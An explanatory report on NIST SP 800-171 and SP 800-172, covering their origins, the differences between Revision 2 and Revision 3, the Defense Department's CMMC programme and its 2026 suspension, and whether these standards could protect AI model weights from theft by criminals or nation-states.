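# NIST SP 800-171 and SP 800-172: security requirements for ordinary and state-sponsored attackers, and their use for AI model weights

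## What are SP 800-171 and SP 800-172, and who has to follow them?

NIST Special Publications (SP) 800-171 and 800-172 are lists of security requirements for organisations outside the US federal government that hold sensitive government information. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a technical agency within the Department of Commerce, writes both. SP 800-171 is the baseline, and SP 800-172 supplements it for the small share of this information that state-sponsored intruders are likely to pursue. Neither covers classified information, which has its own rules. An organisation has to follow either one only after it signs a contract or other agreement that includes it. Most of the organisations that do so are defense contractors, ranging from aircraft makers to small machine shops and university laboratories.

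### The information these rules protect

The government's term is controlled unclassified information, or CUI: information that is not classified but that a US law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect. (The legal definition is a little wider, and also takes in information that such an authority merely permits an agency to control.)

If a machine shop makes a bracket for a military aircraft, the engineering drawing on its computers is CUI, in the category the government calls controlled technical information. According to the National Archives' *CUI Category* pages, this category covers technical information with a military or space application, including engineering drawings, data sets and source code.

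Plenty of CUI is unrelated to weapons. A 2015 copy of the National Archives' *CUI Registry*, the public list of approved categories, includes information about a farmer's land, operations and conservation practices. A university team that receives such records from an agency to study soil erosion therefore holds CUI. The University of Texas at El Paso also gives student records and health information as examples.

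The governing regulation, reproduced in the eCFR's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), excludes from CUI any information that a private organisation keeps in its own systems and that neither came from an agency nor was created or held for one. If the same machine shop designs a bicycle frame and sells it commercially, the drawings are not CUI, however commercially valuable they are, because the definition requires a link to the government.

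### From an executive order to a contract clause

Federal security policy reaches a contractor, such as a machine shop, through five documents: an executive order, a regulation, a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-171 itself, and a clause in the contract.

Before 2010, each agency invented its own labels for sensitive unclassified material. President Obama's Executive Order 13556, *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2010), called the result an "inefficient, confusing patchwork" and put the National Archives in charge of replacing it with one system. The Archives took almost six years to issue the regulation that did so, 32 CFR Part 2002. The Archives' accompanying notice, *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2016), reports that more than 100 different markings were in use before the order.

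The regulation divides computer systems into federal and nonfederal. A federal information system is one that an agency runs, or that a company runs on an agency's behalf, such as a benefits database that a contractor hosts for the government. Federal systems fall under SP 800-53, NIST's full catalogue of security controls, whether an agency or a company runs them. All other systems are nonfederal, including the machine shop's office network, because the shop holds the drawing only to make the bracket.

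Agencies may not treat a nonfederal system as their own, so they cannot hold it to all of SP 800-53, the federal catalogue of security controls. The regulation directs them to use SP 800-171 instead. NIST wrote SP 800-171 by taking the SP 800-53 controls for moderately sensitive information and removing those it judged to be the government's job or to have little to do with keeping information secret.

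None of this by itself requires the shop to do anything. Private organisations may adopt or ignore NIST's guidelines. The regulation applies directly only to executive-branch agencies and reaches everyone else "indirectly", through agreements with those agencies, such as contracts, grants, licences or information-sharing arrangements. For defense work, the usual instrument is a contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, which requires the contractor to meet SP 800-171 and report cyber incidents. If an agency's mission requires it to share CUI with someone who has not signed an agreement, the regulation requires only that the agency tell the recipient that the government "strongly encourages" protecting it.

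A new edition from NIST therefore changes nobody's duties on the day it appears. When NIST finalised a revision of SP 800-172 in May 2026, the law firm Wiley advised its clients in *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026) to plan for the new text before the Defense Department adopted it. The regulation, as displayed in the eCFR in June 2026, still cited the 2015 edition of SP 800-171, which NIST had since revised three times.

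While the National Archives was drafting the regulation, several universities told it that SP 800-171 would be extreme and expensive for them, because researchers work on open, decentralised networks that nobody monitors closely. They asked for lighter controls. The Archives refused, reasoning that the duty to protect the information comes from law and stays the same when an agency gives someone else a copy, however hard or costly the protection is and whoever has to provide it. This is a sound argument about the obligation. Whether the measures in SP 800-171 protect the information well enough to meet it is a separate, empirical question, and the Archives' reply did not depend on the answer.

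Civilian agencies have been slower than the Defense Department to write these duties into contracts, though some have acted on their own. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, published a guide in 2026 on how its contractors should protect CUI (JD Supra, *New GSA Guidance on Protecting CUI in Contractor Systems*). Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026) reports that on June 23, 2026, the council that writes the government's purchasing regulations proposed a uniform framework that would extend the obligations to civilian agencies' contractors. Starks (2026), in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish*, reported on October 7 that the rules were close to completion and would give contractors 72 hours to report a breach.

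### How the government rates sensitivity

The term "moderate" in the account above comes from FIPS 199, a 2004 standard that federal agencies use to rate their information against three security objectives. Confidentiality means that people without authorisation cannot see the information. Integrity means that nobody can improperly alter or destroy it. Availability means that the people who need it can get to it on time. A spy who copies the bracket drawing breaches its confidentiality, a saboteur who changes one dimension breaches its integrity, and a criminal who encrypts the shop's files for ransom takes away their availability.

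For each objective an agency asks how much damage a failure would do, and picks one of three impact levels. NIST's *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199* (2004), a bulletin that explains the standard, defines them as follows:

| Impact level | Expected harm | What that could look like |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | The organisation does its main work noticeably less well; minor financial loss or minor harm to people |
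| Moderate | Serious | The organisation does its main work significantly less well; significant financial loss or harm to people, short of death or life-threatening injury |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | The organisation cannot perform one or more of its main functions; major financial loss, or deaths |

The ratings can differ between objectives. In the bulletin's example, an agency's purchasing system holds sensitive contract information, which the agency rates moderate for confidentiality and integrity and low for availability. The system also holds routine administrative information, which the agency rates low for all three. The system takes the highest rating for each objective, so its ratings match those of the contract information.

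The CUI regulation rates CUI as at least moderate for confidentiality. An agency that wants stronger protection on a contractor's system has to require it in an agreement, and SP 800-172 provides requirements for that purpose.

An impact level measures the damage a leak would cause, not who might try to cause one. Two files can both be rated moderate even if nobody is interested in one and a foreign intelligence service has years to spend on getting the other. NIST wrote a second document, SP 800-172, to address this.

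### The two tiers

SP 800-171 sets the baseline requirements. When a contract calls for them, they apply to every component of a nonfederal system that processes, stores or transmits CUI, and to the components that protect those. Revision 2, the edition the Defense Department enforces, has 110 requirements on matters such as who may log in, what the system must record and how staff respond to an incident. They are meant to keep CUI confidential, and they are the same whether the CUI is a drawing of a bracket or test results for a missile.

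SP 800-172 adds enhanced requirements to the SP 800-171 baseline. They are for CUI that belongs to a critical program or a high value asset, the government's labels for work or systems important enough to attract an advanced persistent threat (APT). An APT is an adversary with the expertise and resources to pursue one target repeatedly, by several routes, while adapting to its defences. When NIST released the first edition of SP 800-172, it said the supplement was needed because it had not written SP 800-171 to deal fully with "high-end threats" of this kind. SP 800-172 assumes that such an adversary may get in anyway, and much of it concerns detecting, confusing and containing an intruder. It covers integrity and availability as well as confidentiality.

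No category of CUI triggers the enhanced requirements automatically. *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2025), the final public draft of the current edition, leaves it to each agency to decide which of its programs are critical, which requirements to select, and whether to write them into a contract. Ross and Pillitteri do not expect any agency to need the full set in every case. A contractor may therefore have to meet all of the requirements in SP 800-172, a few of them, or (far more often) none.

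The Defense Department, also called the Department of War since September 2025, checks its contractors through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme. Level 1 covers 15 basic safeguards for contract information that is non-public but less sensitive than CUI. Level 2 covers the 110 baseline requirements, and Level 3 adds part of SP 800-172. The Department of War's *About CMMC* says that the department suspended the programme's second phase on July 13, 2026, but that the contract clause remains in force. For now, the department relies on contractors' self-assessments and a few government-led assessments.

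### Publication history

- June 18, 2015: The first edition of SP 800-171 appears, as NIST's *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Information Systems and Organizations*.
- June 2019: NIST circulates a draft of additional requirements against the APT, under the number SP 800-171B.
- February 2, 2021: NIST publishes the finished version of that draft as a separate document, SP 800-172.
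- May 14, 2024: NIST (2024) issues Revision 3 of SP 800-171, which follows the structure of SP 800-53 more closely.
- May 13, 2026: NIST issues Revision 3 of SP 800-172.

Revision 2 of SP 800-171, the edition still in force for defense contractors, dates from February 2020.

SP 800-172 has no Revision 1 or Revision 2. NIST went straight from the first edition, published in February 2021, to Revision 3 in 2026. It described the jump as a one-time change to match the numbering of SP 800-171, whose third revision had come out two years earlier. The publication record in *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026) confirms that the 2026 edition directly supersedes the 2021 one.

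### Why these standards come up in discussions of AI

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer may spend enormous sums on computing power and research to produce them, but they are stored as files, and anyone who copies the files can run the model without repeating that work. They can also remove the developer's restrictions on its use. Like the bracket drawing, weights are unclassified and sit on a private company's computers, and a thief only needs to copy them.

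Model weights are legally different from the drawing. The definition of CUI excludes information that a company creates for itself, such as the weights of a model it trains for its own business. Unless the company trained the model for an agency, neither SP 800-171 nor SP 800-172 requires it to protect the weights in any particular way. It could still adopt either one voluntarily, and a government could use their text in a new rule.

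People look to these two documents because they are the best-known US rules for valuable unclassified information in private hands. Thousands of companies have worked through SP 800-171, the baseline, and assessors know how to check it. People worried about the theft of model weights also like the division into tiers, because they tend to separate criminals, who take what is poorly guarded, from nation-states, which may want one particular model badly enough to keep trying for years. SP 800-171 seems to be meant for the ordinary attacker and SP 800-172 for the state-sponsored one.

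The resemblance may be superficial, because NIST wrote both documents for contractors' drawings, records and software. It chose the baseline controls based on how much harm a leak would do to an agency's work. The question is therefore whether an AI developer could expect to keep its weights from criminals by meeting SP 800-171, and from a nation-state by also meeting SP 800-172.

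## What does the baseline require, and which attacker does it assume?

NIST made SP 800-171 by cutting down SP 800-53, the federal catalogue of controls. Those cuts mostly determine what a contractor has to do today and what it may leave undone.

### How NIST made the list

SP 800-53 has a set of controls for each impact level, and NIST started from the moderate set. *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations* (Ross, Viscuso and colleagues, 2016), which is Revision 1 of SP 800-171, explains the method. Revision 2 keeps Revision 1's requirements almost word for word.

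SP 800-171 takes 31 broad requirements from FIPS 200, a standard on minimum security for federal systems, and 79 more specific ones from the SP 800-53 controls. One broad requirement is to train staff for their security duties, and a more specific one is to train them to recognise signs that a colleague may be a threat.

Their appendix gives one of three reasons for every control they deleted on the way. The moderate selection has about 260 entries (controls, plus additions that strengthen them), and NIST deleted more than half:

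| Reason for deletion | Entries deleted | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The federal government's job | 18 | Accepting federal identity cards; having an official formally authorise the system |
| No direct bearing on confidentiality | 58 | Fire protection; emergency power; spam protection; automated tools for real-time analysis |
| Expected of organisations anyway | 61 | A written incident response plan; independent assessors; automatic alerts from monitoring systems |

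NIST deleted controls it considered irrelevant to confidentiality, and most of these deletions are reasonable. For example, it removed all but one of the controls on contingency planning, which keep an organisation running after a disaster, because a fire can destroy a drawing but does not leak it. It kept the control on backups because a thief who steals a backup also gets the drawing.

Other deletions are harder to defend. NIST dropped spam filtering, which may have no direct bearing on confidentiality, but attackers often get their first password through a fraudulent email. NIST also dropped the checks that detect altered software, although an intruder who can alter a company's software may be able to use it to copy files. Ross and colleagues themselves point out that confidentiality and integrity often depend on the same mechanisms.

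NIST deleted 61 controls because it assumed organisations would implement them anyway, and this is the weakest part of its method. In the same document, NIST warns that some organisations may lack the structure or resources to satisfy every requirement, and allows them to substitute equally effective measures. A small machine shop that struggles to meet the written requirements is unlikely to implement dozens of these controls routinely without being told to. Yet NIST acknowledges that the strength of a company's security depends on how fully it implements these controls. Revision 3 no longer deletes controls on the assumption that organisations already implement them.

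NIST holds that its editing did not lower the protection that moderate confidentiality requires, but it does not present the resulting requirements as complete. *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations*, Revision 3 (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024), describes them as "a subset of the controls that are necessary" to keep CUI confidential.

### What the 110 requirements cover

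Revision 2 sorts its requirements into 14 families. Those on access, identity and communications hold 49 of the 110.

| Family | Requirements | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | 22 | Who may use the system, what each account may do, remote and wireless access |
| Awareness and training | 3 | Teaching staff the risks and their duties |
| Audit and accountability | 9 | Logs that trace actions to individuals |
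| Configuration management | 9 | Inventories, secure settings, control over changes and new software |
| Identification and authentication | 11 | Proof of identity, passwords |
| Incident response | 3 | Handling, reporting and rehearsing for attacks |
| Maintenance | 6 | Repairs, and the people and tools involved |
| Media protection | 9 | Storage, transport and disposal of paper, drives and backups |
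| Personnel security | 2 | Screening people, and protecting systems when they leave or change jobs |
| Physical protection | 6 | Locks, visitors, work away from the office |
| Risk assessment | 3 | Judging risks, finding and fixing weaknesses |
| Security assessment | 4 | Checking the controls, a written security plan, plans to close gaps |
| System and communications protection | 16 | Network boundaries, encryption |
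| System and information integrity | 7 | Correcting flaws, blocking malicious software, watching for attacks |

Eight of the measures give a fair idea of the whole.

Least privilege (requirement 3.1.5) means giving people only the access their jobs need. In the machine shop, the engineer working on the bracket can open its drawing, but the receptionist cannot. Only a few people should have privileged accounts, which can change security settings or create other accounts, and they must use ordinary accounts for ordinary work. The Defense Department's *CMMC Assessment Guide Level 2* (2024), written for assessors and contractors, gives the example of an administrator who needs to search the web for how to reset a broken application. The administrator should search from an ordinary account on another computer, so that an attack during the search captures only that account.

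Multifactor authentication (3.5.3) means proving one's identity with at least two kinds of evidence, such as a password and a code from a phone. Revision 2 requires it for every login over a network, and also for administrators who log in directly at a machine. Other employees may log in directly with only a password. Contractors can choose the technology and need not issue the smartcards that federal employees carry.

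The audit logging rules (3.3.1 and 3.3.2) require a contractor to keep records good enough to investigate unauthorised activity and to trace each action to one person. The contractor must also protect the records from tampering (3.3.8), since an intruder has reason to delete them. Without these records, a company may never find out what an intruder took, although they do not prevent the intrusion itself.

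Patching means repairing known flaws in software. The contractor must scan for weaknesses (3.11.2), fix them according to its own risk assessment (3.11.3), and correct flaws "in a timely manner" (3.14.1). Revision 2 does not set a deadline in days.

Boundary protection (3.13.1) controls traffic between the company's network and the internet, and at important boundaries inside the network. The network must block all traffic by default and allow only what the company has permitted (3.13.6). Public-facing machines such as web servers go on a separate part of the network, so that someone who breaks into one is not already in the part that holds the drawings.

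If a contractor relies on encryption to keep CUI confidential, the cryptography must have passed the government's validation programme (3.13.11). A strong product that nobody has submitted for validation does not meet the requirement. Encryption protects a drawing on a lost laptop or sent over the internet, but it does little against an intruder who has logged in as an engineer, because the system decrypts files for the engineer's account.

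Media sanitization (3.8.3) addresses leaks that require no hacking. A company must wipe or destroy anything that has held CUI before discarding or reusing it, and must remove CUI from equipment sent out for repair. A company could easily overlook an office copier whose internal drive has stored a scan of the bracket drawing.

The incident response requirements (3.6.1 to 3.6.3) cover preparing for attacks, detecting and analysing them, containing the damage and recovering. The contractor must report incidents to the designated authorities and test its ability to respond. SP 800-171 sets no deadline for reporting, so any deadline has to come from the contract.

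Many other requirements also let the company set a number, such as how many wrong passwords will lock an account or how long an unused account stays active. DoD expects each organisation to choose a number of login attempts that fits its own risk. Two companies can therefore both comply even if one is much easier to break into than the other. A contractor can also record permanent exceptions in its security plan for equipment that cannot meet a requirement. NIST gives computer-controlled machine tools as an example.

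### A criminal intrusion, step by step

Suppose a criminal group wants the machine shop's files, to sell them or to threaten to publish them. The shop meets all 110 requirements.

The group sends the engineer an email with a link to a copy of the shop's login page. The shop has trained her to be suspicious of such messages (3.2.1), and its software scans files from outside as she opens them (3.14.5), but this email has no file to scan. Spam protection might have caught the message, but NIST deleted that protection from the list. No other requirement prevents a busy engineer from typing in her password.

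The criminals then try the password on the shop's remote access service. The limit on failed logins doesn't stop them, because they have the right password. Multifactor authentication makes the attack harder because they also need the engineer's second factor, but how well it works depends on the type of factor. If it is a six-digit code from her phone, the criminals can collect it through the fake page too and enter it on the real page within seconds.

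Revision 2 requires logins to resist replay, the reuse of a recorded login (3.5.4). The NIST commentary that DoD reprints counts time-synchronised one-time codes as resistant. These codes prevent a criminal from using a stolen code the next day, but not from relaying it immediately.

Suppose the group gets in as the engineer and looks for the file server. Her account can open the bracket folder because she needs it for her job, so the criminals can read it too, along with everything else she can read. Several requirements would hinder them if they had phished the receptionist instead. Least privilege would keep the receptionist's account out of the project folders, internal boundaries might keep her computer from reaching the server, and prompt patching would leave fewer flaws they could use to take over another account.

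The criminals still have to get the files out. A network that blocks traffic by default may stop a transfer to an unfamiliar server. The shop must also watch outbound traffic for signs of attack (3.14.6). But if staff regularly send files to customers through a file-sharing site, the criminals can use the same site, and their transfer will look much like normal work.

NIST deleted automated real-time analysis and automatic alerts from the list, so an organization whose staff review the logs once a week could arguably comply. It might discover the theft several days late, though the logs should still show which files to report as stolen.

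Full compliance would therefore stop a group that has only a stolen password. It would make the theft slower and riskier for a more capable group, but would not reliably stop one that relays login codes and targets an employee with the right access. Neither technique requires the resources of a state. This analysis is hypothetical, and real breaches of contractors are better evidence.

### Requirements based on harm, not on an attacker

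The 110 requirements mention only one type of adversary, the insider, in the requirement to train staff to spot insider threats.

SP 800-171 instead assumes a level of harm: "The confidentiality impact value for CUI is no less than moderate." It is impact-based, meaning that its requirements come from the controls for that level of harm.

A threat-based standard is built around what a particular attacker could do. If the attacker is a group that relays login codes, for instance, the standard would require a login method that defeats relaying. An AI developer that adopted SP 800-171 for its model weights would have to do this analysis itself, because a "moderate" rating does not indicate which thieves the measures would stop.

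There is some basis for reading SP 800-171 as protection against ordinary attackers. NIST did not write it to deal fully with high-end threats, and a well-run company might have most of its measures in place anyway. But this does not make the baseline sufficient against all lesser attackers, and NIST does not claim that it is. Ross and colleagues advise organisations to review the full moderate selection of controls, including the deleted ones, to make sure they have enough protection against "cyber and kinetic threats" to their work.

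The Defense Department imposed the baseline on contractors partly because foreign states were stealing from them, so the government did not reserve it for ordinary attackers. In its proposed rule for CMMC, DoD (2023) described SP 800-171 as what contractors already had to implement for sensitive unclassified information, and proposed further requirements only for "certain priority programs". The department's assessment guide describes a Level 2 certification, which tests only the baseline, as added assurance that a contractor can protect CUI "at a level commensurate with the adversarial risk", and does not limit that risk to criminals. NIST's commentary on the baseline also mentions states' methods once, where it recommends logging the use of administrators' powers to reduce the risk from insiders and "the advanced persistent threat".

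NIST chose the enhanced requirements with the APT in mind, but whether they apply depends on a judgement about the value of the information. In the 2025 draft of SP 800-172, Ross and Pillitteri count a program among the "potential targets" for an APT once an agency has called it critical. The agency does not have to show that anyone has tried to steal from the program.

That judgement can be wrong. A foreign intelligence service may want drawings from a program that no agency has called critical, perhaps because they show a bracket that fits several aircraft. The contractor that holds those drawings will usually have only the baseline requirements to protect them.

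## What did Revision 3 of SP 800-171 change, and why is Revision 2 still enforced?

NIST published Revision 3 of SP 800-171 in May 2024 to supersede Revision 2, but more than two years later the Defense Department still holds its contractors to Revision 2. Revision 3 has fewer requirements, but many of them are longer and more exact, so a contractor that already complies with Revision 2 would have to redo a good deal of work. The department blocked the switch for its contractors twelve days before Revision 3 came out. It has since said that it will adopt Revision 3.

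### A shorter list of longer requirements

Revision 3 has 97 requirements in 17 families, compared with 110 in 14 families in Revision 2. Three of the families are new, and each has three requirements:

| New family | What its requirements cover |
|---|---|
| Planning | Written policies and procedures; the system security plan; rules of behaviour for users |
| System and services acquisition | Security principles for designing systems; products that their makers no longer support; outside service providers |
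| Supply chain risk management | A plan for risks from suppliers; ways of buying that reduce those risks; security requirements and processes for the supply chain |

Revision 3 also drops the division between broad requirements taken from FIPS 200 and more specific ones taken from SP 800-53. All requirements now come from SP 800-53 Revision 5 and closely follow its wording. NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) explains that the agency made the change because many organisations had said they were overwhelmed by the number of security frameworks, and shared wording would at least align two of them.

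Revision 3 withdraws 33 of the old requirements, but NIST merged many of them into other requirements rather than dropping their content. For example, Revision 2 has separate requirements for protecting CUI while it travels over a network (3.13.8) and while it is in storage (3.13.16). Revision 3 withdraws 3.13.16 and covers both in 03.13.08.

GovWin IQ's *NIST Finalizes Guidelines for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* counts 19 new requirements and 46 significant changes in Revision 3. Subtracting the 33 withdrawn requirements from Revision 2's 110 and adding 19 gives 96, but Revision 3 has 97, and its contents list shows 20 new numbers. One of the 20 is probably an old requirement that NIST moved, possibly the system security plan, which was 3.12.4 in Revision 2 and is now 03.15.02 in the planning family.

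In earlier editions, NIST assumed that organisations would implement 61 controls without being explicitly required to. User feedback showed that organisations were not implementing or assessing some of them, including basic ones such as written policies and procedures. Revision 3 therefore adds explicit requirements for policies and procedures and for an incident response plan.

### One requirement in both editions

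The rule on failed logins shows how the drafting changed. Revision 2 tells the contractor to limit unsuccessful login attempts and leaves the rest open. Revision 3 breaks the same rule into parts, most of which contain a blank that somebody has to fill in:

| | Revision 2 (3.1.8) | Revision 3 (03.01.08) |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts allowed | A limit, with no number | A blank for the number |
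| Period in which they count | Not specified | A blank for the length of time |
| What happens at the limit | Not specified | One or more of: lock the account for a set time (another blank), lock it until an administrator releases it, delay the next attempt, notify an administrator, or take some other action |

Suppose the machine shop locks an account after 50 wrong passwords. Under Revision 2, it could argue that it has set a limit. Under Revision 3, it could still argue this if it chose the number itself, but it would clearly fail the requirement if its customer had written "five" in the blank.

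NIST made similar changes throughout. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Final Version of NIST SP 800-171 Revision 3* points out that Revision 3 drops the word "periodically", which Revision 2 uses for tasks such as updating the security plan. Revision 3 has a blank for the frequency instead. Revision 2 also requires contractors to correct software flaws "in a timely manner", and Revision 3 replaces that phrase with a blank for the number of days or hours.

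Revision 3 could weaken the encryption requirement. Revision 2 requires government-validated cryptography, but Revision 3 leaves a blank for the type of cryptography and recommends validated products only in its non-binding discussion. An agency could fill in the blank with the old requirement, but if it leaves the choice to the contractor, the contractor may choose cryptography that hasn't been validated.

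### Why 97 requirements can be more work than 110

To assess a contractor's compliance with a requirement, the assessor decides whether each smaller statement in a list is true. NIST's *Assessing CUI Security Requirements* (2024), the guide for checking Revision 3, lists six statements for the login rule above and 28 for account management (03.01.01). Of those 28, six are about whether somebody has filled in the requirement's blanks, such as how long an account can sit unused before the company disables it. The other 22 are about whether the company meets the completed requirement, with separate statements for creating, enabling, modifying, disabling and removing accounts.

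The machine shop may have managed its accounts sensibly for years without writing any of this down. To satisfy an assessor, it would now need a policy, a list of permitted account types, deadlines, and records showing that it followed them.

NIST argues that much of this work was already implied. It reports that assessors using the older editions disagreed about what would satisfy a requirement, and that some organisations complained that the wording was too open to interpretation, while others liked the openness. If NIST is right, a contractor with a strict assessor would notice little difference, and the added detail would mainly stop a lenient assessor from accepting less. This argument seems right for a requirement like account management, where most of the 22 statements describe ordinary good practice. It is less convincing for the supply chain family, which would require many small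 firms to write a plan they have never had.

### Who fills in the blanks

NIST calls the blanks organization-defined parameters (ODPs) and does not set their values. A federal agency may set them, alone or with other agencies. If no agency has set a value, the contractor must choose one. Once chosen, a value becomes part of the requirement, and an assessor can check it.

The Mondaq article and GovWin IQ both give 49 parameters, while other published counts run as high as 88. Ross and colleagues list the parameters in an appendix with 80 lines, spread over 50 of the 97 requirements, so 49 seems to be a count of the requirements that contain parameters, not of the parameters themselves. Two of the 80 lines contain a second parameter inside the first, as in the login rule, which makes 82. Splitting up the longer lines gives a higher number still. For instance, one line covers the "functions,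 ports, protocols, connections, and/or services" that a company will prohibit or restrict, which a reader could count as five.

The Pentagon office behind CMMC and several civilian agencies objected to the parameters in the first draft, according to *DOD, agencies raise concerns over tailored controls in proposed NIST CUI publication* (Friedman, 2023). One objection was that the parameters left the document "neither a standard nor scalable", because each agency could write its own version into its own contracts. If the machine shop made brackets for two agencies, one might want it to disable unused accounts after 30 days and the other after 90. The shop would then have to follow the stricter rule everywhere or run two systems. NIST cut the number of parameters to 34 in the next draft, by the count Mondaq uses, and then restored 15 in the final version.

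In April 2025, the Defense Department dealt with most of this problem for its own contractors by issuing a memorandum with a single set of values for the blanks in Revision 3. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) says these "fill-in-the-blank" options increase flexibility. The memorandum removes most of that flexibility for companies with only defense customers, which they would probably prefer. It does not bind civilian agencies, which could still choose different values.

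An organisation that adopts SP 800-171 voluntarily has no agency to set the values that Revision 3 leaves open. If an AI developer announced that it had met Revision 3 for its model weights, readers would learn little unless it also published its values, because it could have allowed itself a year to fix a serious software flaw. Using the Defense Department's values would avoid the suspicion that it had chosen lenient ones.

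### Gaps that Revision 3 leaves open

Revision 3 still omits three controls that might have helped the machine shop against the phishing attack described earlier: spam filtering, automated real-time analysis of network activity, and automatic alerts. NIST has changed its stated reasons for leaving out two of them.

NIST now classes spam protection as adequately addressed by other controls, but its table does not identify them. It has moved automatic alerts to the group of controls with no direct bearing on confidentiality. This is hard to accept, because an alert is one of the few things that might interrupt a theft in progress. Checks for altered software remain in the same group.

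So the criminals in the example would face much the same obstacles under either edition. Revision 3 would matter mainly at a company that had done the minimum under Revision 2's vague wording, such as one that took months to install security updates. With a firm deadline in the contract, attackers would have fewer known flaws to exploit at that company, and an assessor could more easily fail it.

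### How the Defense Department kept Revision 2

Defense contracts would have been an exception to the rule that a new NIST edition binds nobody until an agency adopts it. The standard text of the defense contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires whichever revision is in effect when the government issues its solicitation (the invitation to bid). Any contract the department put out to bid after May 14, 2024 would therefore have required Revision 3 from the start, before anyone had chosen values for the blanks in its requirements.

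A second difficulty was that the department had already proposed its CMMC rule, which named Revision 2 as the version assessors would test against. According to *Crisis Averted*, by Summit 7, a company that sells compliance services, contractors would have had to implement Revision 3 to satisfy the clause while maintaining Revision 2 to get their certificates.

On May 2, 2024, the department issued a class deviation, an order that changes a purchasing rule for a whole group of contracts without rewriting the regulation. It replaced the open reference in the clause with Revision 2, and it has no end date. The department presented the order as a delay to give industry time for "a more deliberate transition", although the title of a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, *"Miss Me with Rev. 3," Says DoD* (2024), suggested a rejection. Contractors were relieved. Lockheed Martin called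 the deviation "just-in-time" in a notice to its suppliers, *Cyber DFARS, NIST SP 800-171 DOD Class Deviation* (2024), and expected the eventual move to Revision 3 to be a significant undertaking for the industry.

In a February 2025 briefing, *CMMC Alignment to NIST Standards* (2025), the Department of Defense promised to adopt Revision 3 through future rulemaking and told contractors that they could start on it early, provided they still met Revision 2. The department also acknowledged that it would need a new way of scoring. The current method starts from 110 points and deducts one, three or five for most unmet requirements, so scores range from 110 down to −203, and the lowest pass is 88. Those deductions were set for the 110 requirements of Revision 2 and cannot simply carry over to the different list of 97 in Revision 3.

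The memorandum with the parameter values followed two months later. Crowell & Moring's *DoD Specifies Implementation Requirements for NIST 800-171 Cyber Standard* (2025) described it as a possible sign that the department would soon write Revision 3 into both the contract clause and CMMC. This was a reasonable inference because the values have no use under Revision 2. However, the department brought the CMMC rule into force in November 2025 with Revision 2 still in it, and stopped the rollout eight months later.

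### The 2026 suspension

CMMC was to take effect in phases. In the first, contractors assessed themselves. In the second, due to begin on November 10, 2026, many contractors holding CUI would have needed a certificate from an independent assessor. On July 13, 2026, the department suspended the second phase and everything planned after it, and gave a new CMMC Reform Task Force 60 days to review the programme.

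The Department of Defense's main reason for suspending the third-party audit requirements was the burden on business. According to Faegre Drinker's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Third-Party Audit Requirements*, the department called the programme "structurally incompatible" with its need to expand the defense industry quickly. Regulatory Oversight (2026) reports a Small Business Administration estimate that certification could cost a small firm up to about $593,800. Many firms would presumably pay much less, but a machine shop with a few government orders a year might well give up those orders rather than pay even a fraction of that amount.

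The suspension did not change the security requirements or the duty to report cyber incidents. A contractor that holds CUI assesses itself against Revision 2 every three years, and a company official affirms each year that it still complies. The government also carries out some assessments itself. According to McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026), the Justice Department can still sue under the False Claims Act to recover money from companies that make false statements to the government.

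On September 3 the department issued another class deviation, which made the suspension a contracting rule. Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026) reports that the deviation orders contracting officers to remove third-party assessments from contracts, and that reversing it will take more than lifting a suspension would have. The law firm McDermott adds that officers must change existing contracts before the government next extends them or at the next routine amendment.

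The full title of this order, Class Deviation 2026-O0025, Revision 3, has misled people. "Revision 3" refers to the third revision of that deviation, not to Revision 3 of SP 800-171. According to Kiteworks' *CMMC Phase 2 Pause*, the order writes the July suspension into the department's purchasing rules. Contractors still follow Revision 2 of SP 800-171 under this order, even if a headline says that "DFARS Revision 3" is in force.

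### What the task force heard, and what it proposed

The department asked industry for comments by August 14. Kirsten Davies, its chief information officer, told a conference in September that it had received more than 1,100 responses, totaling over 10,000 pages. She said that more than half of the respondents supported the pause and some degree of reform (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). This is weak evidence about contractors in general, because respondents chose to answer and the department had announced beforehand that it would use the answers to "definitively reduce compliance and cost burdens" (reprinted by the SBA Office of Advocacy).

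The details of the responses are more informative than the vote. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* summarises an investigation that Federal News Network published on October 26, based on internal summaries of 997 responses, 509 of them from the defense industry. Respondents often complained about the cost of software licences, specialised systems and documentation, and about not knowing which information they had to protect. Some also mentioned the price of outside assessments. Hive Systems sells CMMC services and has an interest in the programme's survival, but it fairly distinguishes the cost of assessments from the cost of meeting SP 800-171. Most of the costs respondents described come from meeting SP 800-171, which contractors have been required to do for years, and suspending the assessments does not reduce them.

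The government is partly responsible for the uncertainty about which information needs protection. Davies's office acknowledged that the department marks CUI inconsistently. If a customer sends the machine shop unmarked drawings, the shop has to guess which of its computers fall under the rules, and if it is cautious, it may secure its whole network because of one file.

The task force's options became public in late October. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) describes them as short- and medium-term steps. According to Hive Systems' summary, the short-term steps include more consistent guidance for assessors, better marking of CUI and a clearer account of which systems the rules cover. The medium-term steps include giving credit for work done under other security frameworks, changing how long contractors have to close certain gaps, and moving to Revision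 3 of SP 800-171. The task force also discussed restarting Phase 2 in a narrower form. At the end of October, the department had not approved any of these options or set a new deadline.

### Whether to move to Revision 3

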